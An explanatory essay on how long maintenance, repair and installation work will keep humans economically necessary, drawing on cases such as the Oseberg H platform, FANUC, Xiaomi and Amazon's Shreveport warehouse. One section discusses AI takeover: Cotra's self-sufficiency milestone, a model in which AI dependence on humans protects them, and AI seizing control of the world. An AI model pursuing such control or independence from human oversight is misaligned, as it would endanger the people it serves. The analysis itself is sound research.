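# How long physical maintenance and installation will keep humans economically necessary

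## What it means for humans to be still needed

Machines do much of the routine work in modern factories, warehouses and energy plants, and some sites run for hours or even months with nobody on the floor, which engineers call lights-out operation. People still install, service and repair the equipment at these sites. How long this will last matters for forecasts of wages and economic growth, and for whether advanced AI systems could one day do without humans.

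Operators run Oseberg H, an oil platform in the Norwegian part of the North Sea, from a control room about eight kilometres away. Equinor, the oil company that operates the platform, described it in *Production start at Oseberg Vestflanken 2* (2018) as fully automatic and unmanned, with no facilities, "not even a toilet", and maintenance campaigns planned once or twice a year. The designers worked to keep these visits rare, and *Unmanned Oseberg wellhead platform engineered for 25-year lifespan*, an article in the trade magazine Offshore, mentions extensive use of corrosion-resistant alloys. When Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, audited a visit in 2023, the crew's only jobs were a general inspection, work on the crane's control unit and some valve actuators (the devices that open and close valves), and cleaning with a high-pressure washer.

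On 30 May 2025, eighteen people were on the Oseberg H platform for one of these campaigns. They had crossed from a service vessel by gangway. A hydraulic hose in the gangway burst at its coupling, and the gangway caught on the platform's railings and threw sparks. The manager at the field centre shut down production, and a rescue helicopter winched all eighteen people off. Nobody was hurt, but the platform produced nothing for 21 hours. Havtil found that the hose was a temporary substitute for steel pipes. A part of the gangway had broken two weeks earlier, and the old pipes did not fit the replacement. In October, a second hose failed while three people were on the platform. The supplier's night-shift mechanic had run short of the right couplings and used another type.

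On most days, Oseberg H produces oil with nobody on it. On that day in May, 41 people were on it or beside it, and production stopped only because of the equipment that had brought them there. Whether the platform "needs" people depends on what the word means, and so does any estimate of how long physical maintenance and installation will keep humans economically necessary.

### Five kinds of work

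The physical work around an automated plant falls into five kinds:

- Routine operation is the repeated work the plant exists to do, such as welding the same seam or moving the same box.
- Clearing faults means getting a stopped machine going again when nothing has broken. Someone frees a jam, picks up a dropped part or presses reset.
- Scheduled servicing comes before a failure. Technicians clean, lubricate and swap worn parts on a timetable.
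- Repair comes after one, and includes finding out what went wrong.
- Installation means putting new equipment in place, connecting it, and testing and adjusting it until it runs. The testing and adjusting is called commissioning.

Maintenance here means clearing faults, scheduled servicing and repair. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes a standard vocabulary for engineers, defines it more broadly. The IEC's *maintenance* (2015) includes management and supervision as well as technical work, so a head count based on that definition will be higher than a count of people who do the hands-on work. Scheduled servicing roughly matches what the IEC calls *preventive maintenance* (2024), work that limits wear and makes failure less likely. Technicians can sometimes do it while the machine is running.

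Companies usually automate routine operation first and other kinds of work much later, if at all. Repetition explains a good part of this. A company pays once to design, build and test an automatic solution, then recovers the cost over every cycle. It can justify a lot of engineering for a weld that a line repeats thousands of times a day, but almost none for a seized valve that someone frees once in three years.

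Whether people are still needed also depends on how predictable the work is. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that a process plant may automate normal running and shutdown but leave start-up and abnormal conditions to people. She added that designers who try to eliminate the operator still give the operator the tasks they cannot think how to automate, so people end up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks".

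Reaching the work is also a problem, because a repairer has to go to the fault, while a factory can bring parts to a robot. The journalist Timothy B. Lee raises this in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a published debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. His examples include climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable and moving through crawl spaces to connect it. Automation also creates more of this work, since someone has to install and maintain every robot that takes over a routine job.

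This order may not always hold. Designers can remove the need for maintenance instead of automating it, as they partly did at Oseberg H by choosing corrosion-resistant metals. Bainbridge was also writing in 1983 about control systems that followed fixed rules. If AI systems learn to diagnose faults that are new to them, unpredictability will protect human work less than it did then, and the case for a long human role will depend more on cost, access and the quality of robot hands.

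### Four claims about need

Someone who says that an automated system "still needs humans" may be making any of four claims.

The weakest sense of "still needed" is that people are present. Presence is easy to observe but shows little about whether the work depends on them, partly because companies use "unmanned" for very different arrangements. When Havtil audited Valemon, another Norwegian platform, in 2015, the operator planned two weeks with a crew aboard followed by four weeks without, which is far more time aboard than one or two visits a year. People may also be on site because a law or an insurer requires it, whether or not the machines would run without them.

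A stronger claim is that output would fall if the people left and nobody replaced them. How soon it would fall depends on the work they did. Without people to clear faults, a busy line may stop within hours. Without servicing, the damage may take weeks or months to show. Without installation, output may hold up for years, until the equipment wears out or customers want a different product. The claim therefore needs a time period, because two forecasters who agree on every fact about a plant can still disagree about whether it needs people if one is thinking of a week and the other of a decade.

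People are economically necessary when withdrawing their work would cut output by much more than the work costs, because no substitute exists at a comparable price. Unlike the previous claim, this one assumes the owner can respond by buying a robot, redesigning the machine, or replacing a whole unit that a technician would have repaired. People remain necessary unless one of these options is available in sufficient numbers for roughly what their work costs. For example, a technician is still necessary if a repair robot works perfectly but costs a hundred times the technician's wage.

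The last claim is that the system is not yet self-sufficient. Cotra, of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone in January 2026. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, such that if every human suddenly died "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". This condition is very demanding because robots would have to maintain and eventually replace the power supply and the buildings. To keep growing, the AI systems would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips.

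Under Cotra's definition it is not enough for AI to be capable of all this. Suppose AI systems could run robots that maintain power stations, but people still do that work and few such robots exist. If everyone died, the AI systems might not manage to build the robots in time. Cotra expects companies to close a gap of this kind within a couple of years of having the capability, and says that anyone who strongly disagrees has a real disagreement with her about the future. She also expects an ambiguous period, with people doing a few tasks here and there and nobody sure how replaceable they are. (She thinks self-sufficiency more likely than not within ten years; Lee's median is fifty.)

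The milestone matters because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy themselves. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) formalizes this argument by modeling humans and AI systems as two populations, with repeated shocks that shrink the AI population. If AI depends entirely on people to restore it, it cannot eliminate them without risking its own survival. If it can restore itself, that protection disappears, and humans may thrive or decline depending on how well the AI systems' aims stay in line with theirs. The protection in the model comes from total dependence, so a few remaining repair jobs would protect people much less. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take control of the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

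Cotra expects milestones short of self-sufficiency to matter more for policy. They concern how many people a given population of AI systems requires, and whether those people must be experts or could follow an AI system's instructions through an earpiece (AI-directed labour). She guesses that AI systems now require tens of millions of people.

### One plant, four answers

In an imaginary plant that makes pump housings, robots do all the routine operation, and no one is in the building at night or at weekends. On weekdays eight technicians clear faults and service and repair the machines, at a cost of $4,000 a day. The plant earns $100,000 a day after materials. A vendor then starts offering repair robots that do the technicians' whole job for $5,000 a day. Some years later, when the price has dropped, the owner buys them.

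| | Today | Repair robots on sale | Repair robots in place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are people present? | On weekdays | On weekdays | No |
| When does output fall if all human work for the plant stops and nothing replaces it? | Within days | Within days | After months, as spare parts run out |
| Are the technicians economically necessary? | Yes | No | No |
| Could the plant carry on with no humans anywhere? | No | No | No |

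In both columns, the same eight people do the same work, and output would drop within days if they walked out and the owner did nothing. But today losing them would cost the owner most of $100,000 a day, while once the robots are on sale it would cost an extra $1,000. The owner then keeps the technicians because they are slightly cheaper than the robots.

Real cases will be messier. If the vendor needs a year to deliver, the technicians are still needed for that year. If the robots can clear faults and do the servicing but not the repairs, perhaps two of the eight are still needed, and those two can negotiate their pay from a strong position.

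Once the robots are in place, the site has no people, but it is still far from self-sufficient. Its spare parts come from other factories, its electricity from a grid that crews maintain, and its repair robots from a company that employs technicians. Some of these workers may be economically necessary to the plant even if they never visit it, and a forecaster who counts only the people on site will miss them.

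### Having a job is different from being necessary

While the robots are on sale but the owner has not bought them, eight people have jobs that robots could do for $1,000 a day. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models a similar situation for a whole economy. Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of work, including physical work through machines, given enough computing power. Computing power is scarce, so a person who does a task frees some of it for other uses, and that saving is worth paying for. Wages therefore stay above zero but cannot exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker. As computing power grows, labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero, even though people still work.

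Restrepo separates bottleneck work, without which growth eventually stalls, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed while everything else expands. He lists maintaining the economy's productive infrastructure as a possible bottleneck. In his model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may keep doing some of it alongside them.

Restrepo's model shows that full employment among technicians, even at good wages, would not prove that the economy depended on them. The model is not evidence that machines will learn to fix a gangway on a moving ship, because Restrepo assumes from the start that some finite amount of computing power can replace any kind of work. For maintenance and installation, that assumption is the point in dispute.

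A great deal of output can depend on very few hours of work, so it is also a mistake to take low employment as a sign that people aren't needed. Oseberg H provides very little employment because its crews visit only for short campaigns. But Equinor planned to drill nine wells through the platform, and if nobody could make those visits, the wells would presumably have to shut eventually.

### Terms for measuring the work

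Five terms recur in the evidence on how much human work automated systems use:

- Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average running time from one failure to the next, a measure that the IEC's *mean operating time between failures* (2015) reserves for items that can be repaired.
- Mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time from a failure to restored operation.
- Availability is the share of time a machine is able to work, which is MTBF divided by the sum of MTBF and MTTR.
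- An intervention is any occasion on which a person must act, on site or remotely, for an automated system to go on working.
- The technician ratio is the number of robots, or units of output, that one full-time maintenance worker supports.

MTTR measures elapsed time, but it is easy to misread as hours of labour. The IEC now discourages the phrase "mean time to repair" and prefers *mean time to restoration* (2015). The drilling industry's glossary entry, IADC Lexicon's *Mean Time to Restoration*, counts the time to detect the failure, the wait before work starts, the repair, and the delay before the machine is ready to return to service. Part of the Oseberg gangway failed on 14 May and was back in order on 22 May, so its time to restoration was about eight days. Most of such a period can easily be waiting. Restoration time can also understate labour, because three technicians working together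 for one hour add one hour to it and three to the wage bill.

Interventions need similar care when counted, because a button reset from a control room and a repair that takes a crew a week each count as one.

### The order of the steps

To get from here to a date, a forecaster has several things to do, and each relies on the one before:

1. Choose which of the four claims the forecast is about, and over what period. For wages and growth it is usually economic necessity over years.
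2. Count the people behind today's automated sites, including contractors, remote operators and the suppliers' staff.
3. Turn the failure rates of the machines into hours of human work.
4. Estimate how much of the repair and installation work machines could take over, and at what price.
5. Work out how large the automated economy can grow before the leftover human work starts to limit it.
6. Put dates on the result, with a range that reflects the uncertainty in every earlier step.

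Whether the remaining workers could act as a check on highly automated systems will depend on how many of them there are, how hard they would be to replace, and how soon output would fall if they stopped work.

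## Counting the people behind lights-out factories

*Japan builds factory with no workers*, a November 1981 newspaper story on Papers Past, describes a Yamazaki machine-tool plant with twelve workers, six on each of two shifts. After the second shift went home at midnight, the plant ran for eight hours with nobody on the premises. Yamazaki estimated that a conventional factory would have needed 250 people on every shift.

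The headline was accurate for a third of each day. Later claims about factories without people tend to go wrong in the same way: something true of one process, or one night, spreads to the whole plant as people repeat it. Five questions catch most of these errors:

- Which processes run without people? Companies often quote a figure for "key processes", and they decide which ones are key.
- For how many hours at a stretch, and how often? Machines that can run alone for a month may normally do so only overnight.
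- Who comes in between runs? Someone has to bring material, change worn tools, set up the next job and restart whatever stopped.
- Who does work for the plant from another company's payroll? Contractors, machine makers and system integrators (firms that design and build production lines for others) seldom appear in a factory's headcount.
- What does the headcount cover, and from what year? It may describe one shift, one line or a whole company, and it may be much older than the output figure beside it.

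Work can drop out of a company's headcount when a supplier takes it over. *Skilled Work, Without the Worker* (Markoff, 2012) describes a Kroger grocery warehouse in Arizona where a German storage system eliminated 106 jobs, about a fifth of the workforce. Senior union members maintained the system at first, but the job then passed to the German supplier, which hired its own staff. Anyone comparing Kroger's payroll before and after that change would conclude that the warehouse needed fewer people, although the supplier's staff were still maintaining the system.

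Shift figures understate the number of people employed. Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours of work a year. A full-time employee works roughly 1,750 hours a year, so "one person per shift" means about five people on the payroll.

### FANUC's thirty days

The usual example of a lights-out factory is FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and machine tool controllers. Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023) repeats an estimate that FANUC's robots build 50 robots a day and can run untended for up to 30 days. RCR Wireless traces the 30-day figure to a 2003 CNN article.

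The claim has a basis in fact. The timeline in FANUC's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025) records unmanned machining at night from 1980 and, in 2002, the arrival of robot cells capable of 720 hours (thirty days) of continuous unmanned operation. A robot cell is a small group of machines with a robot that loads and unloads them. The thirty-day figure therefore applies to cells, not to a whole factory, and the timeline does not record how often cells ran that long.

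The figure of fifty robots a day must also be out of date. When FANUC made its 750,000th robot, the International Federation of Robotics put the company's output at around 8,000 a month, about five times that rate.

FANUC describes its plants today as less automated than their reputation. In its company profile, FANUC (2025) reports that its machining factory can run unmanned for long hours, including nights and weekends, and that robots do much of the assembly and testing of new robots. In the factories that build its other machines, workers still assemble spindles and heavy parts alongside collaborative robots, which can share a workspace with people.

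The parent company had 4,793 employees in March 2025 and the whole group had 10,113. The group's staff had grown by 60 per cent from 6,327 in 2016, while its sales grew by 28 per cent. These totals include designers, salespeople and service engineers. FANUC does not publish how many people work in the factories or maintain them, so outsiders cannot calculate the number of such workers for each robot.

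Some of the growth may come from maintaining other companies' automation. FANUC offers maintenance for as long as a customer uses a product. It has more than 280 service locations, has repaired over 2.1 million items, and earns 17 per cent of its sales from service. When its engineers work at a car plant, they count as FANUC's employees, so the plant appears to need fewer workers than it does.

### Philips and Siemens

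Philips assembles electric shavers in Drachten, in the Netherlands. When Markoff visited in 2012, the plant had 128 robot arms and ran three shifts a day, 365 days a year, with several dozen workers on each shift. A sister plant in Zhuhai, China, where people did the assembly by hand, had about ten times as many workers. Markoff reported no unattended hours at Drachten. If "several dozen" meant 36, and staffing was the same every day, the plant would have had about 180 people on its payroll.

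Sprovieri's *Robots Help Philips Shave Assembly Costs* (2012) explains that the German integrator BWM designed and built the lines and the American company Adept supplied the robots. Neither article reports the plant's output or who repaired the robots. Omron's *Future-proof assembly concept for high-end shavers* (2017) puts the number of robots at 200, but that doesn't show whether the staff grew or shrank in the meantime.

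Siemens makes Simatic controllers, the small industrial computers that run factory equipment, at Amberg in Germany. According to Siemens' *Digital transformation*, machines and robots handle 75 per cent of the value chain and the plant makes about 17 million products a year. Siemens does not claim that the plant ever runs unattended. The trade blog Read-out Instrumentation Signpost (2014) reported that the workforce, at around 1,100, was almost unchanged since the plant opened in 1989, while output had grown eightfold. Each product therefore took about an eighth of the labour it once did.

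Combining figures for Amberg can misstate the plant's productivity. In March 2026 (Evertiq, 2026), Siemens announced a new factory in the town, costing over €200 million and including some humanoid robots. The 4,500 people mentioned in the announcement work at two factories, and some of them develop products, so dividing 17 million controllers by 4,500 would understate it. Dividing by the 2014 figure of 1,100 would mix two periods.

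### Xiaomi's phone plant

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, opened a phone factory in the Changping district of Beijing in 2024. BGR's *Xiaomi's Dark Robot Factory Can Make A Phone Every Second Without People* describes it as having no human workers on site. New Atlas quotes a narrower claim from Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, that "100% of the key processes are automated".

People do quite a lot at Xiaomi's smartphone factory. *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Duc, 2026) reports that they load components into the machines that place them on circuit boards, and move assembled phones to the packaging equipment. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* adds supervision and maintenance. Schmidt, who visited in early 2026 at Xiaomi's invitation, reports in *Factory visit at Xiaomi* that he saw people cleaning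 camera lenses under a microscope and technicians responding to alarms. He put the degree of automation at 81 per cent.

Schmidt also reports that Xiaomi's line makes 600 phones an hour with 220 employees, while a conventional line makes 300 an hour with about 450. Xiaomi's line therefore uses about three quarters less labour per phone, but it still needs 220 people.

The total number of workers at the site is harder to find because the published numbers are inconsistent. A line making 600 phones an hour around the clock would produce 5.3 million a year, so two such lines would reach the factory's stated capacity of 10 million a year. Yet Duc and Lei both count eleven lines. At 220 people per line, the site has either about 440 workers or about 2,400, depending on what Xiaomi calls a line. If the 220 are the people on one shift, either total is several times larger.

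| Plant | Time with nobody there | People | Output | What nobody has published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yamazaki, 1981 | 8 hours a night | 12 | Not given | Outside service work |
| FANUC | Up to 720 hours, for robot cells | 4,793 in the parent company (2025) | About 8,000 robots a month | Staff per factory |
| Philips, Drachten, 2012 | None reported | Several dozen per shift | Not given | Who repaired the robots |
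| Siemens, Amberg | None reported | About 1,100 (2014) | About 17 million products a year (recent) | Current staff of the plant |
| Xiaomi, Changping, 2026 | None reported | 220 per line | Over 10 million phones a year at capacity | Total staff, and whether 220 covers one shift |

### Why a stable product helps

An unattended run ends when the material runs out, a tool wears out, a fault stops the machine, or the next job needs a different set-up. A factory that makes one thing can make all of these less frequent. It can stock more of the same material, track how long each tool lasts, and remove the common faults. Each new product requires a new set-up and introduces new possible faults.

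The robots themselves make this worse, because in most factories they repeat fixed motions and need every part to arrive in the same place and orientation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Manufacturing of the Future Won’t Be Human-Shaped* says this is why set-up accounts for most of the cost of installing a robot, and that people would have to reprogram the machines at FANUC or Xiaomi for any change to the process. Siemens' *Lights-out factory* recommends lights-out operation mainly for a standard product on a fixed schedule. For manufacturers with many variants, it suggests a "lights-sparse" plant, in which only some areas run without people. Siemens' own Amberg plant makes about 1,200 products and has 350 changeovers a day, or one every four minutes.

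Variety does not always rule out unattended running, though. Fabco-Air, a Florida company, makes pneumatic valves and actuators in small, highly varied batches, and by 2023 it had run machines unattended for 18 years. According to Machine Design, machinists set up and test each job during the day, and then the lathes run all night and all weekend. Feeders supply metal bars, and robots collect the finished parts and pass them to cameras that measure them. If a tool breaks, the system can shut the machine down.

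In the early years of lights-out factories, a stopped machine automatically phoned someone, who got up and drove in to restart it. Now operators check an app and decide whether the trip is worth it. If the machine had only two hours of work left, they probably won't go in.

Fabco-Air still needs people for changeovers, but it schedules them all during the day. Amberg could hardly do that with a changeover every four minutes. Fabco-Air's unattended work is also easier to leave alone, because it is metal cutting rather than assembly.

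Better machine vision reduces the human work needed to make varied products. Philips makes some 600 shaver models at Drachten, and the mix changes almost daily. Sprovieri describes feeders that shake loose parts onto a tray, where a camera finds the ones a robot can pick up. Changing the product means pouring in different parts and loading a different vision program. If AI lets robots adapt to parts they have not seen before, automation will depend less on a stable product.

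### Tesla's reversal

In early 2018 Tesla was struggling to increase production of the Model 3, its first mass-market electric car. It had tried to automate far more of the work than other carmakers did. In its *TSLA Update Letter 2018 1Q* (2018), Tesla admitted to investors that it had added "too much automation too quickly". It went back to manual or semi-automated work on parts of the battery module line and the system that moved materials, and on two steps of final assembly.

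One machine that gave Tesla trouble placed fibreglass mats on top of battery packs. Musk cited it on an investor call and said that Tesla had "automated some pretty silly things" (Jalopnik, *Tesla Q1 2018 Report*, 2018). He also admitted that the excessive automation was a mistake (Korosec, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’*, 2018). By June, he was telling shareholders that Tesla had tried to automate things that are easy for a person and hard for a robot (Fortune, 2018). Handling a fibreglass mat fits this description because the mat is soft and never lies quite the same way twice. The roboticist Bran Ferren had made the same point to Markoff six years earlier, with the examples of wiggling a radiator into place and slipping a hose on.

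Tesla's trouble came during installation, before the machines reached the steady running that lights-out operation depends on, and they never reached it. The episode therefore shows little about how much maintenance a working line would need. Tesla also called the retreat temporary and kept full automation as its aim. The case is good evidence that robots in 2018 could not handle certain soft or awkward parts at speed, and that a rich, ambitious company could badly misjudge this. It is weaker evidence about what later robots can do.

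### The argument over "dark factories"

Some people in the automation industry think that the factory without workers is a myth. Nieves (2026), in *The ‘Dark Factory’ Myth*, argues that robots carry out predefined actions, while people decide whether those actions are producing the right result. People also program and calibrate the robots, fit flexible components, deal with unexpected defects, and adapt the line when a new product starts. Nieves accepts that a few fully autonomous plants may exist, and objects to treating them as the model for everyone else. (He runs a robotics company, Plus One Robotics.)

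In an interview in *Lights-Out Factories* (McKendrick, 2024), Peter Zornio, the technology chief of the automation company Emerson, said that a plant with no people would need sensors and software for every situation that could arise. He thinks this would cost more than keeping some people on site to respond to the unexpected. He also said that no robot had the skill to fix every piece of plant equipment, for example by changing the diaphragm in a control valve or balancing a pump.

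The best reply comes from China. According to EY, a consultancy that advises manufacturers on such projects, the country accounts for about half of the world's industrial robot installations and has spent a decade preparing workflows, data and safety systems for autonomous factories (*Why autonomous manufacturing matters*). Western companies often limit lights-out work to particular lines or night shifts. Xiaomi's car factory in Beijing has over 700 robots and makes a car every 76 seconds, and Xinhua (2025), China's state news agency, saw few workers in the factory's body workshop. Xiaomi's appliance factory in Wuhan, which began production in December 2025, makes an air conditioner every 6.5 seconds and needs very few workers or engineers, according to All About Industries.

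These plants are fast, and they make it harder to argue that lights-out methods suit only machine shops. But none of these reports includes a headcount, and "few workers in sight" describes only one workshop. Nieves himself lists welding among the jobs that robots already do well. Some of the figures should also be read with care. Gizchina's *Xiaomi’s Wuhan "Dark Factory"* reports that the Wuhan plant processes 90,000 sets a day, but a line making one every 6.5 seconds would produce only about 13,300 a day. The larger figure probably counts goods moving through the automated warehouse.

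Both sides could accept that the best plants have few people on the floor and that none has yet shown it can run without any. They disagree about whether the remaining work will shrink. Zornio's cost argument depends on engineers having to anticipate each situation, and Nieves's depends on robots only executing what people have programmed. Both arguments, like Bainbridge's from 1983, weaken if AI systems learn to handle unfamiliar situations, though robots would still need capable hands to work on Zornio's valves and pumps. A year's payroll for one of the new Chinese plants, including contractors and suppliers' engineers, would be better evidence in this dispute than factory tours.

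### What happens to upkeep

Total labour per unit of output falls in every case that allows a comparison. Maintenance's share of that labour almost certainly rises, because automation removes routine work first. Direct evidence is thin, since none of these plants publishes a breakdown of its labour. Four of Yamazaki's twelve workers were computer technicians, which would be an unusually high proportion in a shop with 250 people on a shift. At Changping, people still load parts and clean lenses, so technicians may well be a minority even there.

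A rising share does not have to mean more maintenance work. Imagine a plant where 100 people, ten of them in maintenance, make 1,000 units a day. After automation, five operators and fifteen maintenance workers make 2,000 units a day:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total workers | 100 | 20 |
| Maintenance share of the workforce | 10% | 75% |
| Maintenance workers | 10 | 15 |
| Maintenance workers per 1,000 units a day | 10 | 7.5 |

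The maintenance share has risen more than sevenfold and the maintenance crew has grown by half, but each unit takes a quarter less maintenance labour than before. Someone can quote the share to argue that automation depends on technicians, or the labour per unit to argue the opposite.

Companies are also reducing the hours that maintenance takes. At a Schneider Electric factory in Shanghai, technicians wear augmented-reality glasses that display equipment data, and a language model searches past cases to recommend a fix. Maintenance time fell by 30 per cent, according to Shanghai Putuo Media Center's *Schneider Electric Putuo factory boosts efficiency by 82% with AI-human collaboration* (2026). At Amberg, software warns operators 12 to 36 hours before a milling spindle is likely to fail. Visitors from Tsinghua University (2025) reported that automated maintenance at Changping reduces the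 need for manual oversight. Technicians in Shanghai still do the repairs, and the warning at Amberg gives people time to respond before the line stops.

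## Counting technicians in robotic warehouses

More is known about maintenance staff in Amazon's warehouses than in any of these factories, because the company has released some figures about its robots and technicians, and journalists have obtained others.

In October 2025 the New York Times published *Amazon plans to replace more than half a million jobs with robots* (Weise, 2025), based on interviews and internal Amazon strategy documents. The story reported that the company's automation team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. Executives told the board they hoped to sell twice as many products by 2033 without adding to the US workforce, which would let Amazon avoid hiring more than 600,000 people. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected the view of one group inside the company.

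The figures depend on Amazon's own estimate of how many people it would have needed without the robots, because jobs that were never created can't be counted.

### Shreveport

The most useful numbers come from a fulfilment centre that Amazon opened in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2024 to store goods and to pick and pack customers' orders. Weise reports that the site has 1,000 robots and 2,000 employees, more than 160 of whom are robotics technicians. According to the internal documents, Amazon employed a quarter fewer people there in 2024 than it would have without automation. After adding more robots, it expected to need about half as many in 2026 as it would without automation. It plans to copy the design at about 40 sites by the end of 2027.

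When it announced the site, Amazon also forecast that fulfilment centres with advanced robotics would need 30 per cent more employees in reliability, maintenance and engineering.

On these figures, technicians make up 8 per cent of Shreveport's staff, or about one for every six robots. If the site's 2,000 staff are a quarter fewer than it would otherwise have needed, it would have needed about 2,667. If its 160 technicians are 30 per cent more than an older design would have had, that design would have had about 123.

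| | Older design (estimated) | Shreveport | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technicians | 123 | 160 | +37 |
| Other staff | 2,544 | 1,840 | −704 |
| Total | 2,667 | 2,000 | −667 |
| Technicians' share of staff | 4.6% | 8% | |

Shreveport therefore has about 37 extra technicians and 667 fewer jobs overall. The design needs roughly nineteen fewer workers in other roles for each technician it adds.

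The 160 technicians are still economically necessary by a wide margin, as long as no machine can do their work at a similar price. They earn at least $24.45 an hour, while pay for regular hourly workers starts at $19.50. If everyone worked full time at those rates, the technicians would cost about $8 million a year and the other staff about $75 million. During a breakdown that stopped the whole building, Amazon would therefore pay idle workers about nine times what it pays the technicians, in addition to any losses from missed orders.

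A shortage of technicians probably won't stop Amazon from copying the Shreveport design. Forty sites like Shreveport would employ about 6,400 technicians, but only about 1,500 would be additional. Since 2019, almost 5,000 people have gone through Amazon's apprenticeship in mechatronics, the mix of mechanical, electrical and software skills that robot maintenance requires.

### How far the figures can be trusted

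The estimate of 37 extra technicians is shaky. Amazon's 30 per cent was a forecast, and the company did not say whether it was comparing buildings of the same size or with the same output. The two baselines may also differ, because the internal documents compare Shreveport with a site that has no automation, while Amazon's older sites already have some. The "quarter fewer" figure is for 2024, but the headcount is from 2025.

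The two sources' figures may cover different groups of workers. Weise counted robotics technicians, but Amazon's maintenance department also looks after conveyors and other distribution equipment, according to Amazon's recruitment page *Put More Opportunity in Your Day*. If the whole maintenance team at Shreveport numbered 250, the same method would give 58 extra technicians and 725 fewer other workers. That changes the technician count a good deal but leaves the comparison much the same.

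Contractors also make technicians harder to count. According to Warehouse Ninja's *An Overview of the RME Job at Amazon Warehouses*, an unofficial guide, outside firms employ some of the maintenance staff in Amazon's buildings, though Amazon has been relying on them less. Some of the growth in Amazon's own technicians could therefore be work that contractors used to do. At Kroger's Arizona warehouse, the work moved from Kroger to its supplier, so comparing the two companies' payrolls would show Amazon gaining technicians and Kroger losing them after broadly similar changes.

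The robot count is the least reliable number. In its announcement, Amazon mentions "thousands of mobile robots" at Shreveport, but Weise gives a total of 1,000 robots. Local radio station 710 KEEL reports more than 70 robotic arms and an unspecified number of mobile robots in *Automation reaches new heights at the 2.5-million-square-foot Shreveport facility*.

Amazon's total fleet suggests that 1,000 robots is too low a figure for Shreveport. Koetsier (2026), in *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, puts the fleet at well over a million robots, perhaps 1.5 million, and the number of operations employees at roughly the same, or about one robot per employee. With 1,000 robots and 2,000 employees, Shreveport would have half a robot per employee, which is hard to believe of Amazon's most advanced warehouse. The figure probably leaves out many of the small wheeled robots that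 carry goods.

If Shreveport really has 4,000 robots, each technician supports 25 of them, not six. Applying the ratio of six to a fleet of 1.5 million would also imply about 240,000 technicians, or one in six of Amazon's operations employees, which is twice the proportion at Shreveport. Six robots per technician is best treated as a minimum. The ratio also includes every technician on the payroll, and if the team covers every hour of the week evenly, only about 32 of the 160 are at work at any moment.

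Technicians per item shipped would be a better measure because it does not depend on what counts as a robot, but Amazon does not publish it.

### Stone Mountain and Tracy

Amazon is also refitting older buildings, including a warehouse in Stone Mountain, near Atlanta, that had roughly 4,000 workers in 2025. Weise reports an internal projection that after the refit it will process 10 per cent more items with as many as 1,200 fewer employees, which would cut the labour per item by about 36 per cent. *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, a longer version of the same article, reports that Amazon planned no layoffs and would let the workforce shrink as people left. Amazon said that the final headcount could change and that some refitted sites would end up with more staff.

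Some employees working on the refit suggested that Amazon emphasise the new technician jobs to local officials. If Stone Mountain had technicians in the same proportion as estimated for Shreveport, their number would rise from about 185 to 240. The 55 added jobs would be better paid, but they would replace fewer than one in twenty of the jobs lost.

Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, by contrast, has added staff. *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund 2026), a Swedish summary of a Business Insider visit, reports that the site has hundreds of robots and more than 3,000 employees, up from about 1,000 when it opened in 2023. Amazon attributes the growth to demand. Robin, a robotic arm at the site, moves finished packages from a conveyor to small mobile robots. The site's manager, Mohammed Khan, estimates that one Robin does the work of two to seven people who used to sort by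 hand.

The Tracy and Shreveport figures are compatible because they use different baselines. The internal documents compare Shreveport with a hypothetical version of the same site without automation, while the Tracy figures compare a busy warehouse with the same warehouse in its first year. Total labour can rise even as robots cut the labour per package, if the number of packages grows faster. IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026) reports that Khan would not predict whether robots would eventually replace warehouse jobs, including his own.

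Amazon says publicly that this growth will continue. In Fortune (2025), an Amazon representative said that a warehouse with many more robots would not have a smaller staff, because more robots would mean more orders, and so more errors for people to sort out and more machines to fix. Hiring has held up so far. Amazon planned to hire 250,000 people for the 2025 holiday season and more than 300,000 for the 2026 season (Arceneaux, 2026, *Amazon’s holiday hiring push includes 4,000 Louisiana jobs*). Many of these jobs are temporary, though, and the argument only works while orders grow at least as fast as labour per order falls. The executives' target of twice the sales with the same US workforce implies that labour per item will halve by 2033.

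### A technician's shift

Amazon describes the daily routine in a job advertisement for one of its maintenance teams. Technicians inspect conveyors, sorting equipment and the building. They carry out planned maintenance from a software-generated list and record what they did. When something breaks down, they find and fix the fault, and if a fault recurs, they look for the underlying cause. The team provides 24-hour cover. An advertisement for another Amazon site mentions shifts of up to twelve hours, loads of up to 49 pounds, ladders, and "full manual dexterity in both hands and wrists".

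Some technicians also install equipment. The job in Amazon's advertisement for a *Senior Mechatronics & Robotics Technician* in Shreveport includes leading other technicians as they install and repair packaging and distribution equipment. A count of technicians therefore includes people who spend some of their hours on installation rather than on maintaining existing machines.

It also leaves out a lot of maintenance. Stenlund reports that people who are not technicians now watch over the robots and clear stoppages at Tracy. Clearing faults is maintenance as defined here, but Amazon's figures include these workers as ordinary warehouse staff. Nobody has published how much time Shreveport's other 1,840 employees spend clearing faults, but if a quarter of them spent an hour of each eight-hour shift on it, that would equal about 58 full-time workers, more than the 37 extra technicians.

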